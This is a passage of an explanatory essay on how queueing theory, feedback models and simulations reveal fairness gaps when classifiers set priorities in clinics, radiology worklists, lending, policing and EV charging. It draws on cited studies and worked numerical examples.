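In many services everyone is seen eventually, and the allocation rule determines how long each person waits. A planner who knows a model's error rates and how busy the service is can calculate those waits with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines.

At a walk-in clinic with one doctor, a model flags the patients it predicts are urgent. The doctor sees flagged patients before everyone else, in order of arrival within each group, and finishes each consultation even if a flagged patient arrives during it. A flag burdened patients at the double-booking clinic, but here it benefits them because it moves them up the queue even when the model is wrong.

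### The two formulas

The average waits depend on three quantities:

- *u* is utilisation, the share of the doctor's time that all patients together take up.
- *h* is the part of *u* that is due to flagged patients.
- *R* is the average amount of work left on the consultation in progress when a new patient arrives, counting zero if the doctor is free.

Flagged patients wait *R*/(1 − *h*) on average, and unflagged patients wait *R*/((1 − *h*)(1 − *u*)).

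Virtamo, in *Priority queues*, derives both formulas by adding up everything a new patient has to wait for. A flagged patient waits for the current consultation to end, which takes *R* on average, and then for the flagged patients already in line. If flagged patients wait *W* on average, the number of them in line is their arrival rate times *W*, and multiplying that by the length of a consultation gives *hW* hours of work. So *W* = *R* + *hW*, which rearranges to the first formula.

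An unflagged patient waits an average of *V* hours. This includes the rest of the current consultation and the time to see the flagged patients already in line, which together take *R* + *hW* = *W*, the average wait of a flagged patient. It also includes (*u* − *h*)*V* for the unflagged patients already in line and *hV* for the flagged patients who arrive later and go in front. The total is *V* = *W* + *uV*, so *V* = *W*/(1 − *u*). Unflagged patients therefore wait twice as long as flagged ones when the doctor is busy 50% of the time, ten times as long at 90% and twenty times as long at 95%.

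The formulas assume that patients arrive at random times and at a steady average rate. They do not cover booked appointments, where waits come from overbooked slots and visits that run late. They also apply only when *u* is below 100%, because otherwise the unflagged line grows without limit.

### A shared queue and two separate ones

Suppose consultations last an hour on average and their lengths are exponentially distributed, so most are short and a few are very long. A consultation in progress then has another hour to go on average, no matter how long it has already lasted. If the doctor is busy 90% of the time, a new patient has a 90% chance of finding a consultation in progress, so *R* is 0.9 hours. Technion's *Priority Queues* (2014) gives the general formula, in which *R* also depends on how much consultations vary in length. If every consultation took exactly an hour, *R* would be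 0.45 hours and all the waits below would halve.

The groups and the model have the same rates as at the clinic with 310 places. In group A 40% of patients are urgent, and in group B 20% are. The model meets equalised odds because it flags 80% of urgent patients and 10% of non-urgent patients in each group. Half the patients come from each group, so it flags 31% of all patients.

The table compares this shared queue with an arrangement in which each group has its own site and doctor, who is also busy 90% of the time.

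| Step | Shared queue | Group A's site | Group B's site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients flagged | 31% | 38% | 24% |
| *h*, which is 0.9 × that share | 0.279 | 0.342 | 0.216 |
| Wait if flagged, 0.9 ÷ (1 − *h*) | 1.25 hours | 1.37 hours | 1.15 hours |
| Wait if not flagged, ten times as long | 12.5 hours | 13.7 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Urgent patients (80% flagged, 20% not) | 3.5 hours | 3.8 hours | 3.2 hours |
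| Other patients (10% flagged, 90% not) | 11.4 hours | 12.4 hours | 10.4 hours |
| All patients | 9.0 hours | 9.0 hours | 9.0 hours |

In the shared queue, urgent patients in both groups wait 3.5 hours on average. The model satisfies equalised odds, so an urgent patient has the same chance of being flagged in either group, and the doctor looks only at the flag. The average waits would differ if one group tended to come at busier times, for instance because its members could only come after work.

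When each group is treated at a separate site, urgent patients in the two groups no longer wait equally long. Group A has more urgent patients, so more flagged patients compete for the front of its line, and more of them overtake the urgent patients the model missed. Urgent patients in group A wait 37 minutes longer than those in group B, even though the model's error rates are the same for both groups and the two doctors are equally busy.

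Unequal workloads can outweigh that difference. If group A's doctor were busy 80% of the time and group B's 95%, urgent patients would wait 2.1 hours in group A and 5.9 hours in group B.

The clinic could remove the gap by merging the two lists into a single queue served by both doctors. Urgent patients in both groups would then wait about 1.7 hours, less than half as long as at group A's site, because neither doctor would sit idle while patients waited for the other. Some patients might have to travel further, which the calculation leaves out.

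An auditor who compared only the average wait of each group would wrongly conclude that the separate sites treat the groups equally and that the shared queue favors group A. At the separate sites, both groups average 9.0 hours, yet urgent and less urgent patients alike wait longer in group A than in group B. The averages match only because a larger share of group A's patients are urgent, and urgent patients wait less. In the shared queue, equally urgent patients wait equally long, but the averages are 8.2 hours for group A and 9.8 for group B.

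The overall average stays at 9.0 hours because of a conservation law that Virtamo attributes to Kleinrock. When all classes of patient need the same time on average, giving priority to some classes moves waiting time from some people to others but cannot change the average wait.

### Which kind of fairness the queue needs

Equal opportunity is enough to give urgent patients in both groups the same wait in a shared queue. Suppose the model still flags 80% of urgent patients in both groups, but mistakenly flags 20% of non-urgent patients in group B and 10% in group A. Urgent patients in both groups wait 3.7 hours, 11 minutes longer than before, because more people are ahead of them. The extra mistakes benefit group B, whose non-urgent patients wait 10.8 hours, compared with 12.0 in group A.

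Calibration gives a very different result. Suppose that, in both groups, 80% of flagged patients and 10% of unflagged patients are urgent. With base rates of 40% and 20%, the model must flag 43% of group A and 14% of group B. It then flags 86% of the urgent patients in group A but only 57% of those in group B. In the shared queue, urgent patients wait 2.8 hours in group A and 5.9 hours in group B. The wait is about twice as long in group B because urgent cases are rarer there and the model flags a smaller share of them, although a defender of calibration can reply that the clinic treats patients with the same predicted risk in the same way.

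### How a small gap grows

A real model rarely has exactly equal error rates. Suppose its developers improve it for group A, so that it flags 85% of urgent patients in that group and still 80% in group B. Nothing else changes, and both groups share a queue.

| Utilisation | Wait if flagged | Wait if not flagged | Extra wait for urgent patients in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6 hours | 1.2 hours | 2 minutes |
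| 80% | 1.1 hours | 5.4 hours | 13 minutes |
| 90% | 1.3 hours | 12.6 hours | 34 minutes |
| 95% | 1.4 hours | 27.3 hours | 78 minutes |

The last column is 5% of the difference between the two waits. At 90% utilisation, that is 0.05 × (12.6 − 1.3) hours, or about 34 minutes, and at 50% it is 2 minutes. An auditor who tested only the model would report a gap of five percentage points in both clinics.

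Those 34 minutes are an average, and individual waits vary widely. In both groups, most of the urgent patients are flagged and wait a little over an hour. But for every hundred urgent patients, group B has five more than group A who go to the back of the line and wait about 11 hours longer than those who are flagged.

Most of the gap arises because group A's urgent patients now wait 31 minutes less than before. The other three minutes arise because group B's urgent patients wait longer. The model works exactly as well for group B's urgent patients as before, but more patients from group A now go ahead of them. Whether group A's improvement is unfair depends on whether one compares group B's waits with group A's or with group B's own earlier waits.

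### Mistakes that delay other people

Under the conservation law, any time a flag saves one patient is added to other patients' waits. In the original shared queue, an extra flag shortens its recipient's wait by about 11.2 hours and lengthens everyone else's waits by the same total. If the recipient is not urgent, urgent patients bear about 1.3 of those hours. Failing to flag an urgent patient is much worse, because that patient alone waits about 11.2 hours longer.

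In *Priority Assignment in Waiting-Line Problems Under Conditions of Misclassification*, Van der Zee and Theil (1961) derived the expected wait in a queue with one server and two priority classes when some customers are in the wrong class. They recommended adding a "mixed" group for customers who cannot be classified with certainty. A customer joins this group when the probability of belonging to the first class falls within a range that depends on arrival rates and service times. According to *Scheduling with Predictions* (2022), Van der Zee and Theil's long-run results apply when the classification errors are known and very small.

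The analysis covers only the mechanism and does not divide customers into demographic groups, but it suggests one way a middle priority class could affect fairness. If a clinic has thinner records for one group, its model will make uncertain predictions for more of that group's urgent patients. Some of those patients would wait at the back of the line under two priority classes, but in the middle under three.

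The two kinds of error can also do unequal harm when the only aim is to keep the line short. In *Scheduling with Service-Time Information* (2021), the server gives priority to jobs predicted to be short. The paper proves that, in a very busy system, it is more important to avoid labelling short jobs as long than long jobs as short. It, too, does not consider demographic groups.

Overall accuracy does not show this difference. The model in the shared queue classifies 87% of patients correctly. A model that flagged fewer patients, 59% of the urgent ones and 1% of the others, would also be 87% accurate, but urgent patients would wait 5.1 hours instead of 3.5.

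Lee, Namkoong and Zeng (2024), in *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System*, study the problem for content moderation, where human reviewers check comments that may break a platform's rules. Each misclassified comment delays others, and a toxic comment does more harm the longer it stays up. Their rule chooses which comment to review next by combining the cost of delay with reviewing speed. It weights the cost of delay by the probability that a comment with a given label belongs to each class, rather than treating the model's labels as true. They prove that no other rule does better as the system approaches full capacity.

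They tested the rule in simulations using real comments on news articles, sorted into ten classes by whether each was toxic and which of five groups it mentioned: white people, Black people, men, women or LGBTQ people. Their rule cut the extra cost of not knowing the true classes by about 30%, compared with treating the labels as correct. In a simpler two-class example, models with the same accuracy (between 75% and 85%) could differ in queueing cost by 30% to 80%.

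Of the main studies here, only this one includes demographic categories, and they describe the people mentioned in a comment, not the people waiting. None of the three toxicity models had equal error rates. The most accurate model classified 88% of comments correctly overall but only 55% in its worst class, while a model trained to do well on the worst-served group scored 84% overall and 67% in its worst class. Lee and colleagues report the total cost of delay, but not how long toxic comments about each group stayed online. A platform could therefore adopt the rule with the lowest total cost and still leave attacks on one group online for longer.

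A model can also be trained directly on the harm caused by waiting. Kellogg Insight's *How a Different AI Approach Can Cut the Queue* (2026) describes research by Simrita Singh, Itai Gurvich and Jan Van Mieghem on sorting chest X-rays into four queues, from critical to routine. The usual method trains a model to identify the disease, then looks up how urgent that disease is. The researchers instead train the model to choose the queue, and penalise it according to the harm of making the wrong patient wait. The model is therefore not penalised for confusing two equally urgent diseases, but is penalised heavily for sending a patient with a collapsed lung to the routine queue.

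The researchers found that the two methods perform equally well only if the diagnoses are always right. The direct method reduced the total harm from waiting by more than 30% in a simulated radiology department, which used 112,120 X-rays and clinicians' rankings of how urgent 13 lung conditions were. Kellogg Insight reports no results by demographic group and no fairness criterion for either model. The total could fall even if one group's urgent patients waited longer, as long as other patients gained more. A hospital using the method would have to check waits separately for each group.

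### When several AI tools share a worklist

Radiologists already work with queues of this kind. An AI triage tool checks each new scan for a particular condition and moves suspicious scans up the radiologist's reading list. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 87 such tools, most of which look for a single condition. In *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2024) calculate how much time one tool saves patients who have its target condition. They find that it saves the most time when a department is busy and short of staff.

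Patients with other urgent conditions wait longer as a result of that saving. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) extends the calculation to several tools and conditions with a model called multi-QuCAD. One of its examples has three kinds of stroke on a single reading list: a blocked artery and two types of bleeding, subdural and subarachnoid. Tools exist for the blocked artery and the subdural bleed, but not for the subarachnoid bleed, although the researchers rank it as more urgent than the subdural one.

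Their figures for how common each condition is and how accurate the tools are can go into the formulas above. Suppose a scan takes 30 minutes to read on average, one radiologist is busy 80% of the time, and all flagged scans form a single priority class. Without any tools, every patient waits an average of 120 minutes. With the tools, patients with a blocked artery wait 38 minutes and those with a subdural bleed 37, while patients with a subarachnoid bleed wait 139 minutes. Even if both tools perform well, the third group waits longer because nobody has built a tool for its condition.

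Mastrianni and colleagues also find that the subdural tool's mistakes can help patients with a subarachnoid bleed. Both types of bleeding show up on the same kind of scan, so the tool sometimes flags a subarachnoid bleed by accident. If the hospital lowers the tool's threshold far enough, these false positives let subarachnoid patients wait less than they would without the tool. Patients with a subdural bleed then save less time, because more scans are flagged along with theirs.

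Hospitals can also rank the flagged scans, so that the radiologist reads suspected blocked arteries before suspected bleeds. In the simulations, this saved more time for the top condition and slightly less for the second. It made almost no difference to patients whose condition had no tool, because they were at the back of the queue either way.

The subgroups in multi-QuCAD are diseases, not demographic groups, but the same mechanism would create demographic gaps if a condition without a tool were more common in one group. That group's urgent patients would wait longer on average even if each tool met equalised odds for its own condition. Auditing each tool separately would miss this gap, because it comes from which conditions have tools.

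Mastrianni and colleagues had no hospital data to check the version with several tools against, but the single-tool model has been checked this way. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, examined 11,252 chest scans at one American hospital, from before and after it introduced a tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. They measured the time from the end of a scan to the first report for patients who had a clot.

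| | Before the tool | After the tool | Observed saving | Predicted saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 68.9 minutes | 46.7 minutes | 22.2 minutes | 29.6 minutes |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 minutes | 42.0 minutes | 2.8 minutes (not significant) | 2.1 minutes |

The same tool saved a lot of time when scans arrived in quick succession and hardly any when they did not, as the queueing model predicted. The model also suggests that a fourth radiologist in working hours would have almost eliminated the saving. Other changes at the hospital over the same four years may have contributed to the difference, although that explanation would have to account for why it appeared mainly in working hours.

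The researchers recorded patients' age and sex but did not break down turnaround times by either or report whether the tool's error rates were equal between groups. If the tool missed more clots in one group, the theory predicts that this group would lose the most during working hours, when a place near the front of the list matters most. *The Implementation Cost of Fairness in Service Policy Selection* (2026) compares waits between two patient groups, but in a simulated emergency department.

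Reading a patient's X-ray sooner does not always mean the patient is treated sooner. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in England in which moving suspicious X-rays up the list had no significant effect on the pathway to a lung cancer diagnosis. The trial covered more than 93,000 X-rays at five hospitals, and patients got neither a follow-up CT scan nor a diagnosis any sooner, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis*. The formulas describe a single queue, and a patient who leaves it early may only join the next one early. If the next queue is the slow one, a gap between groups' waiting times in the first may make little difference to when they are treated, and closing that gap may not help much.

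## Mathematical models of feedback

The queueing formulas assume that the mix of arriving patients stays the same, however long people waited last time. In practice, a schedule can affect who comes back and in what condition. Such feedback can change people or the data. Either way, a rule that looks fair in every round can leave a group worse off over time, although in the models this does not happen under some conditions.

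### How more lending can help or harm a group

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model a single round of lending. Each person has a credit score, and a given score means the same chance of repaying in both groups, so the score is calibrated. The bank lends to people above a threshold, which can differ between groups. Borrowers who repay gain points, borrowers who default lose points, and people the bank refuses keep the score they had. The change in a group's mean score is

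Δμ = Σ π(*x*) τ(*x*) Δ(*x*)

The sum runs over all scores *x*. Here π(*x*) is the share of the group with score *x*, τ(*x*) is the proportion of those people who get a loan, and Δ(*x*) is the average number of points a borrower with that score gains or loses.

In Liu and colleagues' credit example, a borrower's score rises 75 points after repayment and falls 150 after default, so a loan raises the score on average if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan needs a chance of repayment above 80% to profit on average. Liu and colleagues assume that the bank's threshold is always higher than the borrower's.

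An invented group B of 100 people shows what happens as the bank lends further down the list.

| Chance of repaying | People | Average change per borrower | Share of group B with a loan, down to this row | Change in group B's mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | +52.5 | 20% | +10.5 |
| 70% | 20 | +7.5 | 40% | +12.0 |
| 50% | 20 | −37.5 | 60% | +4.5 |
| 40% | 20 | −60.0 | 80% | −7.5 |
| 30% | 20 | −82.5 | 100% | −24.0 |

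Each extra loan goes to someone less likely to repay, so the benefit to the group rises to a peak and then falls. Liu and colleagues call this relationship the *outcome curve*. A bank that aims only to maximise profit lends to the top 20%, and the group gains 10.5 points. Such a bank never lowers a group's mean score, because it refuses everyone a loan would hurt on average. It also refuses the people with a 70% chance of repaying, even though they would benefit.

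In another group, A, 80% of people have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 70% chance. With no fairness rule, the bank lends to 80% of group A. If it has to meet either demographic parity or equal opportunity among the people who would repay, it chooses the most profitable lending rates that satisfy the rule. These rates depend on how large group A is.

| Group A's share of applicants | Group B under demographic parity | Group B under equal opportunity |
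|---|---|---|
| 67% | 40% get loans, mean +12.0 | 40% get loans, mean +12.0 |
| 76% | 60% get loans, mean +4.5 | 40% get loans, mean +12.0 |
| 82% | 80% get loans, mean −7.5 | 60% get loans, mean +4.5 |

When group A is large, turning away its good borrowers is expensive, so the bank prefers to equalise the rates by lending more in group B, well past the peak of the outcome curve. Liu and colleagues distinguish *active harm*, where the group's mean score falls, from *relative harm*, where the group does worse than it would have with no fairness rule. They prove that either criterion can produce improvement, stagnation or decline.

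Equal opportunity does at least as well as demographic parity in every row, but there is no general rule for which is better for the disadvantaged group. Equal opportunity can even reduce lending to that group. Suppose 20% of group B have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 10% chance, while 40% of group A have a 90% chance and the rest have a 70% chance. Without a fairness constraint, the bank lends to 69% of the people in group B who would repay and only 46% of those in group A. If group A makes up 82% of applicants, the cheapest way to equalise these rates is to cut lending in group B from 20% to 13%, which reduces the group's gain from 10.5 points to 7.0. This happens because repayment chances within group B differ so widely that the bank can easily identify the group's few good borrowers.

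The case for a fairness rule is stronger if the bank underestimates how often members of group B repay. The bank then already lends them too little, so a rule that raises lending is less likely to raise it too far. Liu and colleagues also ran the model on American credit scores. Demographic parity lowered the mean score of Black borrowers when the bank lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, but not when it lost ten times as much.

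These results support the claim that a rule can be fair in each round and do damage later, but the damage comes from giving people something that hurts them. A loan can hurt the person who gets it, but a medical appointment seldom does, and being refused an appointment may be much worse than being refused a loan. Liu and colleagues describe how to add the harm of refusal to the model. If each refusal in the first example took 40 points from the applicant, group B would lose 21.5 points on average with no rule and 15.5 under demographic parity at the 80% rate. Demographic parity would then be less harmful than no rule, and the guarantee that a profit-maximising bank does no active harm would no longer hold.

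An institution that can predict these effects doesn't need to use error rates. Liu and colleagues suggest that it could raise the disadvantaged group's mean score as far as possible within a limit on lost profit. In the example, a bank with a large enough limit would lend to 40% of group B. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents ELF, an algorithm that builds a requirement about later effects into the training of a classifier. ELF provably keeps the probability of returning an unfair model below a limit the user sets. With enough data, and under mild assumptions, it will also find a fair model if there is one.

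### What changes over several rounds

Three more recent papers examine what happens when decisions continue to affect the same people. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, keep most of Liu and colleagues' assumptions but define lending as fair if the gap between the groups' mean scores afterwards is within a set tolerance. Their price of fairness is the fraction of profit the bank loses by meeting this requirement, from 0 to 1.

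In a single round, the price can come close to 1 even when the two groups are almost identical. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and everyone would probably default except ten people in group A. All the bank's profit comes from those ten, but each loan to them raises group A's mean score, and nobody in group B would benefit from a loan. If the gap in mean scores is not allowed to widen, the bank must either stop lending or also lend to people in group A who will probably default, to bring that group's mean back down. Jabbari and Wang prove that the price can remain very high when the bank is not allowed to make such harmful loans.

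The result changes over many rounds. Jabbari and Wang prove that simple "investment" policies, which give priority to raising scores, can achieve a low price of fairness while eliminating the gap between groups. The candidates for investment are people like those in the first table with a 70% chance of repaying, who gain from a loan even though the bank expects to lose money on it. As their scores rise, they can become profitable customers, and the early losses matter less the longer the bank stays in business. This limits the pessimistic conclusion, since the conflict between fairness and profit arises largely from considering only one round. It does not vindicate equal error rates, because the policies work by improving people's circumstances. They also require an institution that can wait for profits and borrowers who return.

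Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask when a fairer policy would also be better for the institution. They start with the policies that have the best available trade-offs between fairness and the institution's losses on past data. Each policy then changes people's scores, and the researchers compare the policies again on the resulting populations.

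An applicant with exactly an 80% chance of repaying brings the bank no expected profit or loss today. If the bank lends, the applicant gains 30 points on average and may be a better customer next time. Lowering the threshold slightly therefore costs the bank almost nothing now and can earn it money later. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that policies that give too little weight to fairness are worse for both sides after deployment if accepting disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point leaves them in a state that costs the bank less than refusing them would.

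That condition is sufficient under *Rawlsian* fairness, which depends on how the worst-off group fares and never lowers any group's acceptance rate. *Egalitarian* fairness depends on the gap between groups, so an institution can satisfy it partly by accepting fewer people from the advantaged group. In that case, the institution's gain on the disadvantaged group must also exceed its loss on the advantaged one. Both versions can count either every refusal as a loss to the applicant or only refusals of applicants who would have repaid. Under egalitarian fairness, these two options correspond to demographic parity and a variant of equal opportunity.

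An institution can gain even when applicants become worse off. Suppose a bank measures its losses by accuracy. If an applicant has a 50% chance of repaying, either decision will be wrong half the time. If the applicant then defaults and their chance of repaying falls to 10%, the bank can refuse them and be right 90% of the time. Valdrighi and colleagues warn that a fairer policy may appear beneficial for this reason.

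Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, give another reason to doubt that short-term and long-term fairness must conflict. They call a policy fair in the long term if members of both groups can expect the same total gain in qualifications. They show that this kind of fairness need not conflict with "benefit fairness", a short-term criterion concerned with the outcomes of decisions. They also divide any gap between the groups' expected gains into the direct effect of decisions, the delayed effect through people's later circumstances, and a remainder that comes from the environment alone. A bank that finds a gap could use this division to see how much of it comes from its own policy.

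### When people stop coming

A person who is treated badly may leave instead of returning with a lower score. In *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, Zhang, Khalili and colleagues model the size of each group next month as the number of this month's users who stay plus a fixed number of new arrivals.

Suppose a speech recognition service attracts 100 new native speakers and 100 new non-native speakers each month. If 90% of native speakers and 80% of non-native speakers stay each month, their numbers settle at 1,000 and 500. The company retrains its model to make as few total mistakes as possible, so native speakers as a group count twice as much as non-native speakers. The model improves for the larger group and gets worse for the smaller one. If monthly retention then becomes 95% and 60%, the numbers settle at 2,000 and 250, and the next round of training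 gives native speakers even more weight.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a gap of this kind keeps growing if, whenever one group's share rises, the new decisions keep more of its members and fewer of the other group's. This condition holds, for example, when the institution minimises total error, its decisions respond to the groups' sizes, and people are more likely to leave when their group's average error is higher. Under some conditions, the smaller group disappears from the system.

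Imposing a fairness criterion in every round may not stop the decline. Zhang and colleagues examine a shared threshold, demographic parity, and a criterion they call equal opportunity but define as equal false positive rates. The gap can grow under all three, because none of them necessarily equalises what makes people stay. The institution has to equalise the groups' overall error rates if mistakes drive people away, or their acceptance rates if refusals do. At the walk-in clinic with separate sites, equal error rates would not keep the two groups equally represented if long waits made patients give up.

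The model supports the claim that fairness in each round can fail over time, but it also suggests a remedy when the institution knows why people leave. Their reasons are often hard to find out because people who have left are no longer in the data.

### Records that follow the patrol

Suppose two areas have the same amount of crime, but police happen to have recorded 11 incidents in the first and 10 in the second. Each day one patrol goes to the area with more recorded incidents, and the police record only what the patrol sees. The patrol starts in the first area and never goes to the second, because anything it finds extends the first area's lead. If it finds an incident every other day, after 100 days the records will show about 61 incidents in the first area and 10 in the second. Every entry is true, but the first area now has about six times as many recorded incidents as the second, even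 though both have the same amount of crime.

Choosing the patrol's area at random, with each area's chance proportional to its recorded incidents, keeps the second area from being neglected completely but does not remove the problem. An urn can represent this rule, with one ball for every recorded incident and a different colour for each area. Each day someone draws a ball to decide where the patrol goes, puts it back, and adds another ball of that colour if the patrol finds an incident.

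When the two areas have equal crime rates and start with 11 balls and 10, luck in the first weeks has a lasting effect. The first area's share of patrols usually settles between 30% and 75% and has no tendency to return to half. If the rates are unequal, so that a patrol would find an incident on 60% of days in the first area and 40% in the second, the first area's share approaches 100%. Patrols there find more incidents per visit, which leads to more visits and still more finds.

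The correction records a smaller share of the finds from the area that the patrol visits more often. When the patrol finds an incident, the police add a ball with a probability equal to the other area's share of the urn. If 75% of the balls belong to the first area, a find there has a 25% chance of adding a ball, and a find in the second area has a 75% chance. The patrol visits the first area three times as often, but each find there is a third as likely to add a ball, so these effects cancel out. Each area then gains balls in proportion to its true rate, and the first area's share of patrols settles at 60%.

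Reports from residents also help, because they don't depend on where the police patrol. Suppose residents report incidents on 30% of days in the first area and 20% in the second, and the police add a ball for each report. Without the correction, the first area's share of patrols would settle at about 69%. This is much better than the 100% it would reach without reports, but still above its 60% share of the reports.

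The urn model supports the claim that feedback can distort an allocation even when nobody makes a mistake about an individual case. It assumes that crime rates stay fixed and that patrols do not deter anyone, so it cannot predict what would happen in a particular city. That requires field evidence, such as the Los Angeles patrol trial. The correction also depends on random visits. It would not help the patrol that always goes to the area with the higher record, because that patrol makes no new finds in the second area to give more weight to.

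### Learning a fair allocation from incomplete counts

Sending patrols in proportion to crime is one idea of a fair allocation. *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues, 2018) instead defines an allocation as fair when everyone who should receive the resource has the same chance of getting it, whatever their group. Donahue and Kleinberg applied a similar definition to the two villages. In policing, it means that offenders are equally likely to be caught in every district, within a set tolerance. The definition does not protect innocent people from being stopped more often in one district than in another.

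The fair allocation of police officers depends on how well they can find offenders. For example, suppose two districts have equal populations, with 20 offenders in one and 12 in the other, and there are 16 officers who can each stop one person. If officers stop people at random, the fair split is eight and eight, because an offender's chance of being stopped depends only on the number of officers per resident. If officers always recognise offenders, the fair split is ten and six, which catches half the offenders in each district. Elzayn and colleagues call these extremes random and precision discovery, and accept that real policing lies between them.

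With random discovery, the police need to know only how many people live in each district. With precision discovery, they also need to know how many offenders there are, and their observations are *censored*. If ten officers make ten arrests, there may have been ten offenders or fifty. The police learn the true number only when some officers find nobody to arrest.

Elzayn and colleagues prove that an algorithm can guarantee an almost perfectly fair allocation in every case only if, at some stage, it sends each group enough units for half of its members. Suppose a district has 100 residents, and on one day in five either 50 or 100 of them need aid, but the agency distributing it doesn't know which. If the agency always sends 40 units, all 40 will be used on those days in either case, although each person in need has an 80% chance of getting one if 50 need aid and a 40% chance if 100 do. The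 agency can tell the two cases apart only by sending more than 50 units, and while it does so, other districts get too few.

The problem is much easier if the daily numbers follow a known pattern. Elzayn and colleagues assume a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, in which the average determines the probability of every count. An agency that sends five units each day can then estimate the average need from how often it uses all five. It will do so on 56% of days if the average need is five, and on 97% if the average is ten.

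Elzayn and colleagues' algorithm starts with an equal split. After each round, it estimates the average for every group, accounting for the censoring, and calculates what the best fair allocation would be if those estimates were right. If that allocation would leave a group with nothing, the algorithm repeats the previous one instead, so every group continues to be observed, unlike the second area. They prove that the allocation converges on the best fair one.

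The theorem shows that a fairness rule can work in a system that learns only from its own past decisions, which limits the pessimistic claim. It assumes that the pattern of need is known in advance and that crime does not react to policing. A fairness rule also need not greatly reduce the number of offenders caught. Using crimes reported in Philadelphia, Elzayn and colleagues calculated that 50 officers could catch as many offenders as they would without a fairness rule if the rule let the chance of being caught differ by up to ten percentage points between districts. With 400 officers, allowing a difference of four points was enough.

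### Judging fairness without the refused cases

This problem is harder for courts, employers and banks when they have to rely on selective labels, which record outcomes only for the people they accepted. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) study what an institution can conclude about fairness from such labels. In their model, each decision also affects people's later characteristics, so both routes of feedback operate together.

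The simplest approach is to measure fairness only among accepted people, but this fails. It cannot detect unequal opportunity because everyone in the sample was accepted, so the share of good borrowers who got a loan is 100% in every group, even if the bank refused most of the good borrowers in one of them. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that for two other criteria, equal accuracy and equal qualification, a gap of zero among accepted people also does not guarantee a gap of zero overall.

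An institution can instead use a second model to estimate how refused applicants would have done. Suppose 60% of people in both groups would repay, but the bank refuses 20% of group A and 60% of group B. Its second model underestimates repayment among refused applicants by ten percentage points in each group. The completed records then show repayment rates of 58% for group A and 54% for group B. The model's error is the same for both groups, but the bank relies on it three times as often in group B, which creates a false gap of four points. If group B's true repayment rate were four points higher than group A's, the same errors would make the two rates look equal.

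In general, the distortion is one group's rejection rate times its average prediction error, minus the same product for the other group. If the measured gap and the distortion are each kept within two points, for example, the true gap in qualification or accuracy can be no more than four points. The bank cannot observe its errors on people it refused, but it can estimate them from people it accepted in earlier rounds, giving more weight to those who resemble the people it now refuses. Valdrighi and colleagues built an algorithm that works this way, and in partly simulated settings it came close to the fairness of a system that had data on every outcome.

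The theorem supports the claim that an institution can pass a fairness check in every round and still be unfair, because the check depends on past decisions. It also shows that the institution can correct this if it has at some point accepted people like those it now rejects. The accompanying algorithm therefore encourages exploration, which means accepting some people whom the current model would reject.

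The risks of exploration vary by service. In Liu and colleagues' example, a borrower who defaults on an exploratory loan loses 150 points, so the bank gets better data by putting borrowers' credit at risk. In their paper on delayed costs, Valdrighi and colleagues mention the ethical problem of deciding bail by a coin flip. A clinic that gives an ordinary appointment to a patient it would normally double-book risks only an empty slot.

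## Computer experiments on allocation and scheduling rules

A theorem about queues or feedback usually covers one or two mechanisms, because a proof with many more becomes unmanageable. A simulation can combine more of them. For example, a programmer can simulate a day in which patients arrive at uneven rates, wait for a nurse, and sometimes give up and leave, then measure how many minutes longer one group waited. The programmer can also rerun that day with an extra doctor. But if the simulated patients never give up, the simulation cannot show that long waits drive one group away.

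In an early study, *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020), D'Amour and co-authors simulated bank loans, inspections and college admissions over many rounds and found that a single round can give a misleading picture of the long run. Their loan simulation extended the one-round model of Liu and colleagues.

Results can differ in this way even if nobody's credit score changes. Suppose a bank meets equal opportunity every year by lending to the same share of applicants who would repay in each group, 80% in a good year and 40% in a lean one. If 900 such applicants from group A apply in the good year and 100 in the lean one, and these numbers are reversed for group B, then 76% of group A's good borrowers get a loan over the two years, compared with 44% of group B's.

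### Cars that leave before they are charged

*Outcome-Fair Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Stochastic Deadline Scheduling* (Sharma and Meshram, 2026) simulates a charging station for electric cars that has more parking spaces than chargers. Each car needs a certain number of hours of charging and leaves at a fixed time. The operator knows both exactly, so the study involves no classifier, and prediction errors cannot explain any gap between groups.

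The station is an example of a *restless bandit*, a problem named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A player faces many machines, can play only a few at a time, and wants the highest total winnings. Here each parking space is a machine, and charging the car in it counts as a play. The bandit is "restless" because machines change even when nobody plays them. For example, a car that is not charging still gets an hour closer to leaving.

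The best plan for all the cars together is usually too hard to compute. The *Whittle index* simplifies the problem because it is calculated for each car separately. A car's index is the smallest payment to the operator that would make leaving the car uncharged for an hour as worthwhile as charging it. The operator charges the cars with the highest indices.

In the main simulation, an hour of charging earns 1 and costs 0.2, and the operator pays a penalty of 1.5 for every hour a car still needs when it leaves. If a car has slack, meaning more hours left than it needs, its index is the profit from an hour's charging, 0.8. If it has no slack, skipping an hour loses that profit and also adds 1.5 to the penalty, which the operator discounts by 1% for each hour until it falls due. This raises the index to 2.27 for a car with three hours left and 2.17 for a car with ten.

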